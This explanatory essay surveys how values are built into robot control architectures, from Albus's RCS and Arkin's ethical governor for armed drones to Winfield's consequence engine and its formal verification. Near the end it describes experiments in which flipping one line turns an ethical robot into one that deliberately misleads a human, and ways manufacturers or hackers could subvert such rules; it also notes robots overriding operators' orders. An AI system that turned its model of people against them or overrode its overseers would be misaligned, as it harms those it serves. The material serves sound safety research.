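# Building concern for the environment and for people into robot control architectures

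## What it means to build a value into a robot

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, without a person steering each movement. Vacuum cleaners, warehouse carriers, self-driving cars and care robots all do this to some degree. Their designers usually give them a task and an efficient way to do it, and deal with harm separately, through speed limits, bumpers, fences and emergency stops. Some researchers want concern for the environment and for people nearby to influence which actions the robot chooses. Their designs range from modules that veto actions to robots with built-in needs and robots that consult written principles.

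A robot's control architecture is the arrangement of sensing, modelling, deciding and acting parts that determines what the robot does. A value is a state of the world or of people that the designer wants the robot to favour across many tasks, such as clean water or the safety of a co-worker. Unlike a goal, a value still applies after a task is finished. A robot washing a boat meets its goal once the boat is clean, but keeping the harbour clean still matters on its next job.

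A hypothetical boatyard robot must wash a hull and knows three methods. Method A takes 20 minutes and lets 5 litres of dirty water into the harbour. Method B takes 35 minutes and lets in 0.5 litres. Method C takes 25 minutes and lets in 1 litre, but a human partner has to set up a barrier first. The dirty water is a side effect, meaning a change in the surroundings that the task did not call for. A robot that only minimises time will pick A on every job, even if nobody intended the pollution, because no part of the robot takes the dirty water into account.

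### Reactive, deliberative and hybrid robots

A robot's architecture determines whether it can count litres. A reactive architecture connects sensor readings directly to movements, with little or no internal model of the world. Rodney Brooks made the approach famous in the 1980s with his subsumption architecture, which stacks simple behaviours in layers. The lowest of the three layers in his robot Allen kept it from touching things. Each sonar echo acted as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and the robot moved in the direction of the summed forces. With only that layer running, Allen sat in the middle of the room and rolled away when someone came close.

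Reactive robots respond fast, but designers can build a value into them only as a reflex. A reactive hull washer could shut its nozzle whenever a sensor at the waterline detected dirt, but it could not compare method A with method C, because that requires predicting what each would do over the next half hour.

A deliberative architecture predicts the results of a robot's actions before the robot moves. It keeps a model of the world and uses it to search for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. The search can be slow because it grows exponentially with the number of steps in the plan, and the world may change before it ends. Hybrid architectures therefore put a planner on top and fast reflexes underneath. Ronald Arkin developed one of the first, the Autonomous Robot Architecture, in the mid-1980s. He later designed an "ethical governor" that vetoes forbidden uses of force. In a hybrid,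 the designer can build a value into the reflexes, the planner's comparison of alternatives, or both.

### How value judgment works in Albus's RCS

The Real-time Control System, or RCS, shows the planner's comparison in detail. Engineers at what is now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology first built it for laboratory robots in the mid-1970s and later adapted it to factories, undersea vehicles and army land vehicles. James Albus, an engineer at the institute, wrote the theory down. Albus (1991), in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, divides an intelligent system into four elements:

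- Sensory processing compares what the sensors report with what the robot's model led it to expect, and picks out objects and events.
- World modelling keeps the best current estimate of the state of the world and can simulate what would follow from an action.
- Value judgment computes the costs, risks and benefits of the present situation and of each predicted one.
- Behaviour generation proposes plans, selects one and carries it out.

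In the boatyard, the four modules would work in a loop. Behaviour generation proposes method A. The world model predicts a clean hull after 20 minutes and 5 litres of dirty water in the harbour. Value judgment gives that prediction a score. The modules repeat this for methods B and C, and behaviour generation executes the plan with the best score. If a step fails, an executor immediately switches to a prepared emergency step while the planner looks for a replacement.

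Albus also suggests a form for the number. The inputs *s*ᵢ describe conditions in the world model. Each output *e*ⱼ is what he calls a value state-variable, for example how good or how risky something is:

*e*ⱼ(*t* + d*t*) = (*k* d/d*t* + 1) Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ(*t*)

The weight *w*ᵢⱼ sets how much input *i* contributes to output *j*. The term with *k* also counts the rate of change, so a spill that is still growing scores worse than one of the same size that has stopped. When *k* is zero, the formula is a plain weighted sum. Albus says that each individual may have a different set of "values", meaning a different matrix of weights. On this account, a built-in value is a row of weights in the part of the machine that compares plans.

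The boatyard needs only one such number, *w*, which is how many extra minutes of work the designer would accept to keep one litre out of the harbour. A method's score is its minutes plus *w* times its litres, and the planner picks the method with the lowest score.

| Method | Minutes | Litres | Cost at *w* = 0 | Cost at *w* = 5 | Cost at *w* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | **20** | 45 | 170 |
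| B | 35 | 0.5 | 35 | 37.5 | **50** |
| C | 25 | 1 | 25 | **30** | 55 |

The robot uses A below 1.25 minutes per litre, C between 1.25 and 20, and B above 20. The planner's code is the same in all three cases.

The table leaves out the human partner, who may have other work to do besides putting up barriers. If the designer adds a penalty of *p* minutes to method C for the partner's trouble, C wins over a narrower range of weights, and once *p* passes about 8.3 minutes it doesn't win at any weight. So a designer who cares about both the harbour and the partner has to decide how much weight to give each, and RCS does not specify this. Albus acknowledges that designers, programmers and operators typically define a machine's goals and criteria of success.

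A designer who does not want to set a penalty per litre can instead use a hard constraint, a condition that an action must meet regardless of its other benefits. A limit of 2 litres per hull rules out A, and the robot chooses C because it is the faster of the remaining two. The drawback is that the robot then has no reason to prefer 0.5 litres to 1, since both are within the limit.

Values also have to apply at the right time scale. RCS stacks its four elements in levels, and each level plans roughly ten times further ahead than the one below it, in coarser detail. For an unmanned vehicle, *Engineering of Mind* (Albus, 2001) lists plans of 0.05 seconds for the actuators, half a second for steering and speed, 50 seconds for the vehicle's current task, and 10 minutes, 2 hours and 24 hours for groups of vehicles. The choice between methods A, B and C needs a horizon of at least half an hour.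 A jet that glances off the keel and sprays into the harbour lasts less than a second, so a planner at the upper level would detect it too late. The 1991 design allows for this by putting a value judgment module in every node at every level. It also lets the robot attach values to regions of its map, so that it plans paths around places with a high danger score. A designer could mark the open water beyond the quay this way.

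Albus took much of this part of his theory from the psychology of emotion. His list of value state-variables, which he calls incomplete, includes hope, frustration, love and fear. Although named after an emotion, "fear" in an RCS robot is a number attached to an object or a place, and it changes which plan scores best. "Clean water" would be the same sort of variable, and it would work only as well as the world model's estimate of how many litres are dirty. If the robot cannot make that estimate, the weight on clean water has no effect.

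### Two senses of "by design"

When engineers write that a robot respects privacy or protects the environment "by design", they may mean that the design team followed a process for finding out which values matter and took them into account. Or they may mean that the finished robot contains a mechanism, like the weight *w*, that represents the value and affects the robot's choices.

The best-known example of a process is value-sensitive design, developed by Batya Friedman and her colleagues, which puts values at the centre of design. *Choreographing Trash Cans* (2025) applies the idea to robots in public spaces. It tells short fictional stories about a ten-year-old commuting alone through a metro station, and for each story identifies the values it expresses, the design decisions that led to such a robot and the outcomes that follow. The result is a set of stories for designers to debate.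 In 2021 the IEEE, the professional body of electrical and electronics engineers, issued a standard for this type of work. The standard, IEEE 7000, sets out how a team can collect the ethical values of the people a system will affect, rank them and turn them into requirements.

The HRI value compass (HRI stands for human-robot interaction) is a web tool that helps researchers identify the values at stake in a robot's design. To make it, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, searched four databases for work on social robots and ethics and narrowed 2,079 records to 43 publications from 2006 to 2023. They listed the values that the publications discussed, had two focus groups of technology ethicists review the list, and tried the tool in a pilot study. Under privacy, for instance, their first list includes bystanders who never agreed to a robot's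 presence, the robot's constant presence in private rooms, and continuous data collection. Of the 43 publications, 24 concern healthcare, and all the authors worked in North America or Western Europe, so the viewpoint is Western, as Abbo and colleagues acknowledge. They also excluded service and transport robots, so their review does not cover a hull washer.

*RobotValues* (2026) has since put the compass to a second use, taking values from it as starting points for tests of household robots in situations where human values conflict. One of these values is agency, which the benchmark defines as the user's physical freedom and practical capacity to act on their own beliefs and values, without the robot constraining or forcing them. A test like this measures behaviour, so a robot could pass it whether or not it has an internal part that represents agency.

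A value can be built into a robot in one of these senses but not the other. A team could run a careful process and conclude that the robot needs only a better nozzle, with no value represented in its software, while another team could build a full value judgment module whose weights one programmer guessed. In *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues try to combine the two senses by adding three activities to the analysis phase of ordinary engineering: identify the values the robot should uphold, identify the social norms that hold where it will work, and decide how to link both to formal system requirements. In the boatyard, the value might be a clean harbour, the norm that wash water stays on the quay, and the requirement a predicted discharge below 2 litres per hull. Anyone who later questions the 2-litre limit can trace it back to the norm and value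 behind it.

They are less sure where the values should come from. Participatory methods produce results that people accept, they note, but acceptance does not make a result morally right. They propose that participants write down which values each alternative promotes or demotes, explain their reasons to each other, and then rank the alternatives again.

### Why build values in

The simplest argument for a mechanism is that every robot that chooses between plans already has criteria for choosing, so even the hull washer that minimises time has a value system, though a poor one. According to Dignum and colleagues, the programmer often sets these criteria without much thought, through the order of plans in a file or an implicit rule that usually optimises time, resources or some general measure of utility. They think this works for a robot with one narrow task but fails for one with several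 unrelated tasks, such as a companion for an elderly person, because different interactions call for different criteria.

Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, has made the most detailed case against adding ethics as an afterthought. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, he starts with a robot that has a rule of the form "in situation S, do A" and tries to repair it one patch at a time. The boatyard example can illustrate his argument.

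A list of forbidden actions fails when every option is wrong, because it ignores how serious each wrong is. Suppose method A is wrong because of the dirty water, so it goes on a list that the robot checks before it acts. With A on the list, the robot stands still. But standing still can also be wrong, for example if old toxic paint is flaking off the hull into the harbour while the robot waits. If inaction is added to the list, the robot must take the best action that remains. Now suppose the harbour authority sets a limit of 0.1 litres, which puts B and C on the list too. The rule then returns no action, so the robot stands still, even though that is also forbidden. The robot could instead fall back on the action with the highest utility, but if utility counts only minutes, it picks A, which is the dirtiest of the three and the first to have been forbidden.

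Scheutz concludes that small fixes are not enough and that moral evaluation has to be part of the decision procedure itself. He shows why this is difficult with the example of a robot that can either carry a badly wounded person to hospital or call for help and wait. If carrying the person takes a lot of energy, a weighted sum of moral and other factors may favour waiting, yet intuitively no amount of energy should outweigh a life. The weights would have to change with the situation, and he leaves open how. The robot may also lack the figures it needs, or the time to compute with them. He thinks weighted sums fail altogether for real dilemmas. He proposes that robots instead reason explicitly about obligations, norms and values, as people do, though he admits that it is still unclear what human moral competence consists of.

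The argument is convincing against a bare list of prohibitions but weaker as a general case for moral reasoning, partly because some of Scheutz's examples are failures of perception. In one, a robot vacuum cleaner starts up with a cat sitting on it, and the cat sprains its ankle jumping off. Reasoning about harm would not help a robot that cannot detect the cat. Scheutz sets perception aside to concentrate on decisions, which is reasonable in a short chapter, but a designer has to address perception too.

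A robot with built-in values will also sometimes depart from its orders. If the yard manager asks for method A, a robot that gives the harbour a high weight will favour method C. Scheutz reports that in his earlier experiments with mixed teams of people and robots, people accepted a robot's disobedience to serve the team's goal as long as the robot justified it.

Benjamin Kuipers, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, reaches a similar conclusion from game theory. The standard textbook agent maximises its own expected utility. In *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots*, Kuipers (2016) points to cases where this goes badly for everyone, such as the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding animals to a shared pasture but together they ruin it. He sees moral rules as constraints that let a group avoid such outcomes. For example, if people may drive anywhere, they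 must all go slowly and guard against each other, but if they all keep to the right, traffic is both safer and faster. A harbour is also a commons, since five litres from one hull hardly matter but the same amount from each of several hundred does.

This kind of cooperation needs trust, which depends on signals. Kuipers wants a self-driving car to slow down visibly in a narrow street, for example, so that people can see it responding to the risk to pedestrians. The architecture he outlines has a fast layer of pattern-triggered rules for things like harm and cheating, a slower layer of reasoning that mostly produces justifications, and a still slower social process in which other people's judgments reshape the fast rules. He acknowledged that parts were missing. For instance, the robot would have to recognise from video whether an older boy is bullying a younger one, which he thought might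 be beyond the computer vision of the time.

His argument supports robots that keep to shared rules, but it gives less guidance on whether those rules should be built into the robot or enforced from outside. The herders' pasture survives if a warden enforces the grazing limit, whatever the herders care about. But a warden cannot easily provide the willing partner that method C needs, who has to believe that the robot will wait for the barrier.

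A robot can also show concern for people by doing a task well when it has no reason to refuse. Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* describes a hypothetical case in which Paro, a therapeutic robot, learns that a patient called Sally resists reminders unless they come after a favourite song. A veto could block the reminder but could not choose the right time for it.

### Why keep safeguards separate

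Separate safeguards have long been used outside robotics. An iron that switches itself off after a while has no model of fire or of its owner, and Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* counts such features as the simplest form of machine morality. Their big advantage is that an inspector can test them, in this case by leaving the iron on and seeing whether it switches off. To test a weight of 5 minutes per litre, the inspector would have to work out what the robot would do in every combination of hull, tide, deadline and available partner, and then judge whether each choice was right.

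Dignum and colleagues describe two arrangements that spare the robot much of the reasoning. One is human control, in which a person supervises the robot or the robot supervises the person. It works only if the person knows enough about the situation when stepping in, so the designer has to provide for shared awareness. The other is regulation of the surroundings, which makes the wrong action impossible. Factories already do this by arranging the workplace so that the robot never faces a moral choice. The boatyard could pour a concrete wash bay with a drain and a tank, so that Method A, the fastest, would let nothing into the harbour.

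A wash bay with a drain works very well where the yard can afford one, especially if the robot does a narrow range of work. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, writing in Scientific American, observe that nobody has produced ethical principles that everyone accepts, but that machines typically work in limited domains, where settling the ethical limits is less daunting. In a small enough domain, a few limits and a drain may cover everything. But the wash bay doesn't help with a robot that cleans hulls at their moorings. Dignum and her colleagues propose such arrangements to extend or complement the robot's own decisions, and they reject the idea that add-on features are enough for responsible robotics.

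A yard could use both a weight and a limit. Suppose the planner is meant to have a weight of 5 minutes per litre, and someone types 0.5 by mistake. Method A now has the lowest total, at 22.5, compared with 25.5 for C and 35.25 for B, so the planner selects A. A separate limit of 2 litres blocks it, and the robot goes to find its partner. But the limit fails too if it relies on the same faulty prediction as the planner, such as that method A will spill only 1 litre. The safeguard needs its own sensor in the water to catch that error.

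## Robots that check each action before carrying it out

A safeguard can be a separate module between the planner, which proposes actions, and the motors that perform them. The module checks each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, from the late 2000s, compares proposed actions with written prohibitions and obligations. Alan Winfield's consequence engine, which he and two colleagues tested in 2014, simulates each proposed action and scores the result for the robot and for people nearby.

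### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin designed the governor at the Georgia Institute of Technology for armed military robots, with funding from the US Army Research Office. He hypothesized that autonomous weapons could eventually act more humanely than soldiers do. He took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe it in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* as largely a "bolt-on" component between a hybrid architecture and the robot's actuators. The planner and the reflexes work as before, and the governor checks their output whenever it involves lethal force.

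The governor stores each constraint as a short record that lists whether it is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from, whether it is active, what it means in plain words, and its logical form. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, while the obligations come only from the rules of engagement. One prohibition protects cultural property. Its logical form joins two conditions with AND, so the robot may not attack if it has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

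When the controller proposes to fire, the governor goes through these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings, mission data and the proposed action into logical statements, for example that the target is inside a permitted zone or near a medical facility. It computes them afresh for every proposal.
2. It checks the prohibitions. If even one applies, it suppresses the action.
3. It checks the obligations. Unless at least one calls for force, it suppresses the action.
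4. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to stop the target with little damage to anything else. If no combination is proportionate, the robot does not fire.

When the governor suppresses an action, it reports the constraint responsible to the planner and the human operator, so that the planner can search for another way to continue the mission. In the formal description, the governor replaces a forbidden response with either an acceptable alternative or the "null response", which means doing nothing.

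Arkin and colleagues tried this in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone ordered to attack small groups of enemy soldiers finds such a group at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it may fire. Its controller, which attacks any identified enemy by default, proposes an attack. The governor finds that the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, blocks the attack and informs the commander.

The scenario shows that the logic works once the right statements are in place, but not that a drone could tell mourners from a military parade, or a cemetery from a field. Arkin and colleagues assume that targets can be identified accurately, though they acknowledge that in most situations the technology of the time couldn't do this. They expected better sensors and faster processing to make it possible.

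### Simulated guilt

Predictions of damage can also be wrong, and a governor that checks only before the action cannot correct for this. Arkin and colleagues therefore added an "ethical adaptor". After each strike, the robot estimates the actual damage from its own sensors and from reports from the ground. If the damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, the adaptor raises a number called guilt. Criticism from human operators can also raise it. Arkin and colleagues make clear in a footnote that the number does not stand for any feeling in the robot.

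The formula, which they adapted from a psychological model of when people feel guilty, is

guilt = *a* (β − θ)

Here β is a weighted sum of the harms, θ is a threshold for the individual robot, and *a* shrinks as the mission becomes more important, from 1 for low military necessity to 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. In their example, an unmanned helicopter on a mission of medium necessity drops a guided bomb. It has forecast no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings, but two civilians die and a building is badly damaged. With no deduction for θ, the guilt is

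0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

Each civilian death has a weight of 1. The 50 is for civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, and the 25 is for the building. The total passes the threshold for the most destructive class of weapon, so the helicopter can't use its bombs for the rest of the mission. It attacks the next target with missiles and causes more civilian casualties than forecast. Guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor switches off every weapon, though the helicopter can still do reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission, but an operator can override the restriction.

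Arkin and colleagues call the weights arbitrary placeholders, so the example shows only that the mechanism runs. But its structure already involves moral choices. A civilian death within the allowance adds at most 0.75 points on this mission, while one unit of excess adds 37.5, so the number depends much more on exceeding the allowance than on the deaths themselves. The adaptor also restrains the robot least on the most important missions, because *a* is smallest for them.

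Comparing the forecast with the result would also be useful in a boatyard. A sensor in the water could measure the discharge from each hull, and the robot could lose the use of its high-pressure nozzle for the rest of the day once the discharge exceeded the forecast by a set amount. This would detect a planner that forecasts a spill of only 1 litre from method A, but only after the first 5 litres had entered the harbour.

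### From weapons to patients and caregivers

Arkin's group expected the governor to work outside the military. Arkin and Jaeeun Shim later adapted it for a robot that mediates between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. Parkinson's can stiffen the facial muscles, so an attentive or distressed patient may look indifferent, and a caregiver who misreads this may treat the patient with less respect. According to *How to make ethical robots* (Zyga, 2012), the aim was to protect the patient's dignity, which the group thought earlier work on robot ethics had largely overlooked in favour of physical safety.

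In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe a version of this robot that watches a conversation between a patient and a healthcare adviser. It senses how loudly the patient speaks, whether the patient stands up to leave, and whether the adviser asks the patient to take a medicine. The researchers tested it in four scenarios: "yelling", "quiet", "stay-in-the-room" and "safety-first". The robot intervenes with speech and gestures. In the safety-first scenario, for example, it may warn the adviser that the patient's records show a reaction to the medicine.

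In the clinic, the governor prompts the robot to act based on how two people behave, whereas on the drone it blocked the robot's own actions. The rules are also harder to write. The laws of war are fairly clear about what they forbid, so Arkin and colleagues could use ordinary predicate logic. They thought healthcare would better suit deontic logic, which represents obligation and permission directly. Even with the right logic, the robot's evidence can be ambiguous, since a patient may raise his voice because he is angry or because his caregiver is hard of hearing. Arkin told Zyga that in many domains ethical behaviour is difficult to define at all, and that cultures differ.

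### A 1-litre cap in the boatyard

Suppose the harbour authority allows at most 1 litre of dirty water per hull, and a governor enforces the cap. The planner proposes method A because it is the fastest. The governor vetoes A because the forecast of 5 litres exceeds the cap, and reports the reason. The planner then chooses C, which is faster than B, and asks the human partner to set up the barrier. If no partner is free, the robot uses B.

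The planner still minimises time and gives no weight to litres. Winfield describes this division of labour in Robohub's *Ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges*, in which the checker inhibits unsafe actions and the controller picks among the others as usual. C is exactly at the cap, so a small forecast error could put it over. A careful designer would therefore leave a margin, but with any margin the governor would veto C and the robot would use B every time.

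If the authority lowers the cap to 0.1 litres, the governor vetoes all three methods, leaving only the null response. This default is sensible for a weapon, because holding fire is seldom forbidden, but it is worse for a hull washer, because standing still can also do harm, as Scheutz argued. The governor's obligations do not help, since they can only permit an action that the prohibitions already allow. To choose the least bad of several bad actions, a checker has to compare their consequences.

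### Winfield's consequence engine

Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, thought until 2014 that a robot could not choose its actions by ethical rules. He recalls in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) that he changed his mind while thinking about a person about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A bystander must predict what will happen before stepping in. Engineers already used simulators to test a robot's software before running it on the real machine, and Winfield put a simulator inside the robot's control system to make such predictions.

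Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call the result a consequence engine. It runs alongside the ordinary controller, which could work without it. For each action that the robot could take next, the engine simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone else who is moving. It scores the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision, and passes the results to the part of the controller that selects actions. For a robot and a human who are both near a hole, they give these scores:

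| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |

A short rule then selects the action. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here the robot must go ahead right and bump into the person, even though it normally avoids collisions and would be perfectly safe standing still. The governor would have ruled this action out if one of its prohibitions forbade collisions.

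The engine has to finish its simulations before the person reaches the hole. It repeated the whole procedure every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could cover 300 seconds of simulated movement in each half second. Each simulation looked 10 seconds ahead, so the engine could test about 30 actions each time.

The team used small wheeled robots called e-pucks for the experiments. One had the consequence engine and was called A, after Isaac Asimov, whose fictional First Law forbids robots to let humans come to harm. Others, called H and H2, represented people. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A's software had its position, but H and H2 could not detect it and would drive in if nothing diverted them. They had sensors for avoiding obstacles, so A could make them turn by getting in their way.

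In the first trial A was alone, and it drove around the hole to its goal every time. In every run of the second, H headed for the hole, and A left its route, deflected H and then continued to its goal. Winfield says that, as far as he knows, this was the first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot, meaning one that reasons about ethics when choosing an action.

A depended heavily on outside support. An overhead camera system tracked the positions of all the robots, the simulator ran on a laptop, and the team had programmed the hole into the world model in advance. The engine also predicted H's path as a straight line at constant speed. Rerunning the simulation frequently made up for this, because each run started from H's latest position and the errors shrank as A came closer.

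### Two people at risk

In the third trial, H and H2 headed for the hole at the same time from equal distances. Over 33 runs, A saved one of them in 16 and both in 3, a success rate of about 58% for saving at least one. In the other 14 runs both fell in, as Gizmodo reported.

In many runs A "dithered", as Winfield puts it, turning towards one robot and then the other and reaching neither, although in one filmed run it could easily have got to H2. The engine repeated its check every half second, which had made A accurate in the second trial, but it kept no record of its last choice, so a tiny change in position could reverse the decision. The successes also depended on chance, because the robots never started at exactly the same place or time. Sometimes the engine detected danger to one of them slightly earlier, and A was already on its way.

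A programmer could stop the dithering with a rule such as "finish the rescue you have started" or "save the nearer one". Winfield and colleagues deliberately left such a rule out because they thought it should have an ethical justification and not just an engineering one. This is reasonable for a rule about whom to save, but less convincing for a rule about finishing a rescue, which favours nobody in particular and would probably have saved someone in many of the 14 failed runs.

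*An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a later version with a partial remedy, a similar "Ethical Layer" run on NAO humanoid robots. The layer overrides the robot's current target only if the best alternative scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. This prevents switching over trivial differences. It would not resolve a true tie, because no alternative would lead by 0.2 and the layer would not intervene.

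They tested the layer in four situations that correspond to Asimov's laws, with a second NAO playing the human. The robot avoided a dangerous place when it had no orders, went there when the human told it to, and intercepted the human when the human was heading there. In the last experiment, the human ordered the robot to go elsewhere and then walked towards the danger. The robot stopped the human first and then carried out the order. The same code produced all four results, and only the starting goals, the order and the dangerous location changed. However, the human always moved in a straight line and stopped whenever the robot came within half a metre.

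### What formal verification can prove

Thirty-three runs cannot cover every situation, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine in a form that allows proof. They used model checking, in which software tests whether a logical statement holds in every possible execution of a program. This requires a finite number of situations, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

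They also changed how the engine compares actions. The e-puck software had added up scores for reaching the goal, danger to the robot and danger to the humans. The new engine follows an order of priority. It first keeps only the actions with the lowest total harm to humans, then narrows those to the ones with the least harm to the robot. The ordinary controller then picks whichever remaining action brings the robot closest to its goal. With this ordering, no gain in speed can outweigh harm to a person, a guarantee that Scheutz found missing from weighted sums in his example of the wounded patient.

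Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to prove that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because in some positions the hole was between the robot and a human, and the human sometimes fell in before the robot could get there. They did prove that a human never fell in if the robot had registered that the human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human.

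This held for both humans, which was unexpected, since the robot should sometimes have had to choose between two people it could reach. But whenever both were in danger, the hole blocked the robot's way to the second human. The robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, and the humans had to move at least once before the robot could tell that they were in danger. A probabilistic analysis then showed that the first human never fell in and the second sometimes did. Nobody had written a rule about whom to save, but the layout of the grid and the way the robot broke ties always favoured the same person, which testing by hand could easily have missed.

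A proof of this type shows that the engine picks the action it predicts will be least harmful, but not that its predictions are correct. If they are wrong, a person can still come to harm. Dennis and colleagues say they could not reproduce the original experiment exactly because the physical world has a potentially infinite number of states.

Later researchers have widened the range of things to verify. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) includes the examples of the human approaching a hazard and a program that makes decisions in a smart home, with public code for both. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) covers decisions based on risk, using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. *Formal Raising* (2026) applies verification throughout the development of an AI system, rather than only to check one decision module.

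### Reversing the mechanism

The most damaging criticism of the consequence engine came from Winfield himself. He and Dieter Vanderelst gave a NAO robot a version of the Ethical Layer and had it assist in a game. A second NAO, again playing the human, had to walk to one of two large buttons on the floor. Only the assistant knew which button was correct. It could do nothing, go to either button itself, or point to either one.

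For each of these five actions, the layer predicted where both robots would end up. It then computed a desirability *q* between 0 and 1 for each of them, which rose with the distance from the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, give three ways to turn these numbers into one score:

- Ethical: *q* = *q*(human). When the human headed for the wrong button, the robot pointed to the right one. Otherwise it did nothing.
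- Egoistic: *q* = *q*(robot). The robot went to the correct button itself, whatever the human was doing, and sometimes blocked the way.
- Aggressive: *q* = −*q*(human). When the human headed for the correct button, the robot pointed to the wrong one. When the human was already making a mistake, it did nothing.

The three versions differ in one line of code and predict the human's behaviour in the same way. To help someone avoid a loss, the robot has to know what that person wants and how they will respond to advice, and it can use the same knowledge to cause the loss. In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots, provided that laws and regulators prevented misuse. In the conference version, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), they had serious doubts about putting ethical decision making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Winfield wrote in Robohub's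 *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but he was no longer sure.

They describe three ways the change could happen. A manufacturer could insert subtly exploitative behaviour, a user or technician could choose bad settings, or a hacker could alter the rules of a whole fleet. To prevent bad settings, they recommend ethics that users cannot adjust. As defences against hackers, they consider encryption and a secure server that authenticates the rules, but doubt that either would stop a determined attacker. They concede that hackers can also attack robots that have no explicit ethics, but argue that a small set of rules governing all behaviour is an unusually convenient target.

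The experiment supports the claim that reversal is easy in code of this kind. It is weaker evidence about harm to real people, because the "human" always went wherever the assistant pointed, whereas a person who had lost twice by following its advice might stop.

The conclusion for driverless cars also has a problem, because a car has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid hitting them. Leaving out the ethical layer would therefore not remove the capacity that an attacker needs. The argument is stronger for a robot that would otherwise have no model of people's wishes, such as a care robot that learns which requests a patient will accept.

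The weakness is not limited to simulators. In the boatyard, someone could type −5 instead of 5 for the weight on dirty water. The costs become −5 for A, 20 for C and 32.5 for B, so the robot picks A, and it would prefer an even dirtier method if one were available. A governor that can only veto is harder to turn into a weapon, because reversing it does not give the robot a new aim. But if someone disables it, the robot does whatever its controller proposes, and the controller of Arkin's simulated drone proposed attacking every enemy it identified.

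Some defenders of the research accept that the robots may never be useful in practice. Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?* (2019), a response to doubts about ethical robots in general, argues for continuing the research because it may shed light on ethics, not so that robots can make decisions. This is a fair reason for laboratory work, but anyone who relies on it concedes most of what Vanderelst and Winfield say about deployment.

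### Checkers in 2025 and 2026

In his 2025 talk, Winfield said that no ethical robots existed in the real world and that none seemed likely for some years. Researchers have nevertheless continued to build checking modules, and have moved beyond wheeled robots and imaginary holes. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an assistive robot for rehabilitation. Its designers collect social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements and write them as formal rules, which a separate subsystem enforces while the robot works. They tested the subsystem in simulation and on a real humanoid robot, and report that it ensured compliance with the rules and added negligible running time. Checking is therefore not too slow, at least for that robot, but it can't prevent harm that the rules fail to cover.

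*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies the idea to a robot arm. Its governor combines learned neural networks with explicit rules, which is what "neuro-symbolic" means. It estimates the ethical risk of an intended action from the action's meaning, while other parts detect nearby physical hazards. This could catch a harmful instruction before the arm moves. The governor would not detect a hand entering the workspace during a harmless task, so the arm still needs ordinary safety sensors.

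*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) puts an ethics module with its own reasoning unit inside a robot that learns from rewards. The designers wanted the robot to base its choices on moral reasons, and they note that using rewards alone means judging an action only by its consequences.

### Built in or added on?

Arkin and colleagues call their governor a bolt-on, yet in the same paper they ask engineers to build ethical behaviour into robots from the outset and not "as a post hoc activity". The two statements are compatible if "from the outset" refers to the design process and "bolt-on" to the finished machine. The drone's controller does not take civilians into account, since all of the drone's restraint comes from the governor and the adaptor. In Albus's RCS, by contrast, the planner could not compare plans at all without the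 value judgment module.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered spreading ethical evaluation across the whole controller, which they think is closer to how people work. They chose a separate layer because it can act as a fail-safe just before the robot moves, and because engineers can inspect and verify it independently. The ethical layer in the 2014 robot was less separate than it appears in the diagram, because the robot used one sum of scores both to reach its goal and to decide when to attempt a rescue. Dennis and colleagues had to separate goal-seeking from ethical evaluation before they could prove anything about the ethical part.

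Some critics say that such a robot has no ethics and is merely "safety plus". Winfield and colleagues reply that the intention behind an act makes it ethical, and that a robot's designers have intentions even though the robot does not. They also quote a moral philosopher who grants that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration. This is a much weaker claim than that the robot can choose the right action all things considered, but it is enough to count human safety among the robot's values, since the consequence engine favours human safety whatever the current task is.

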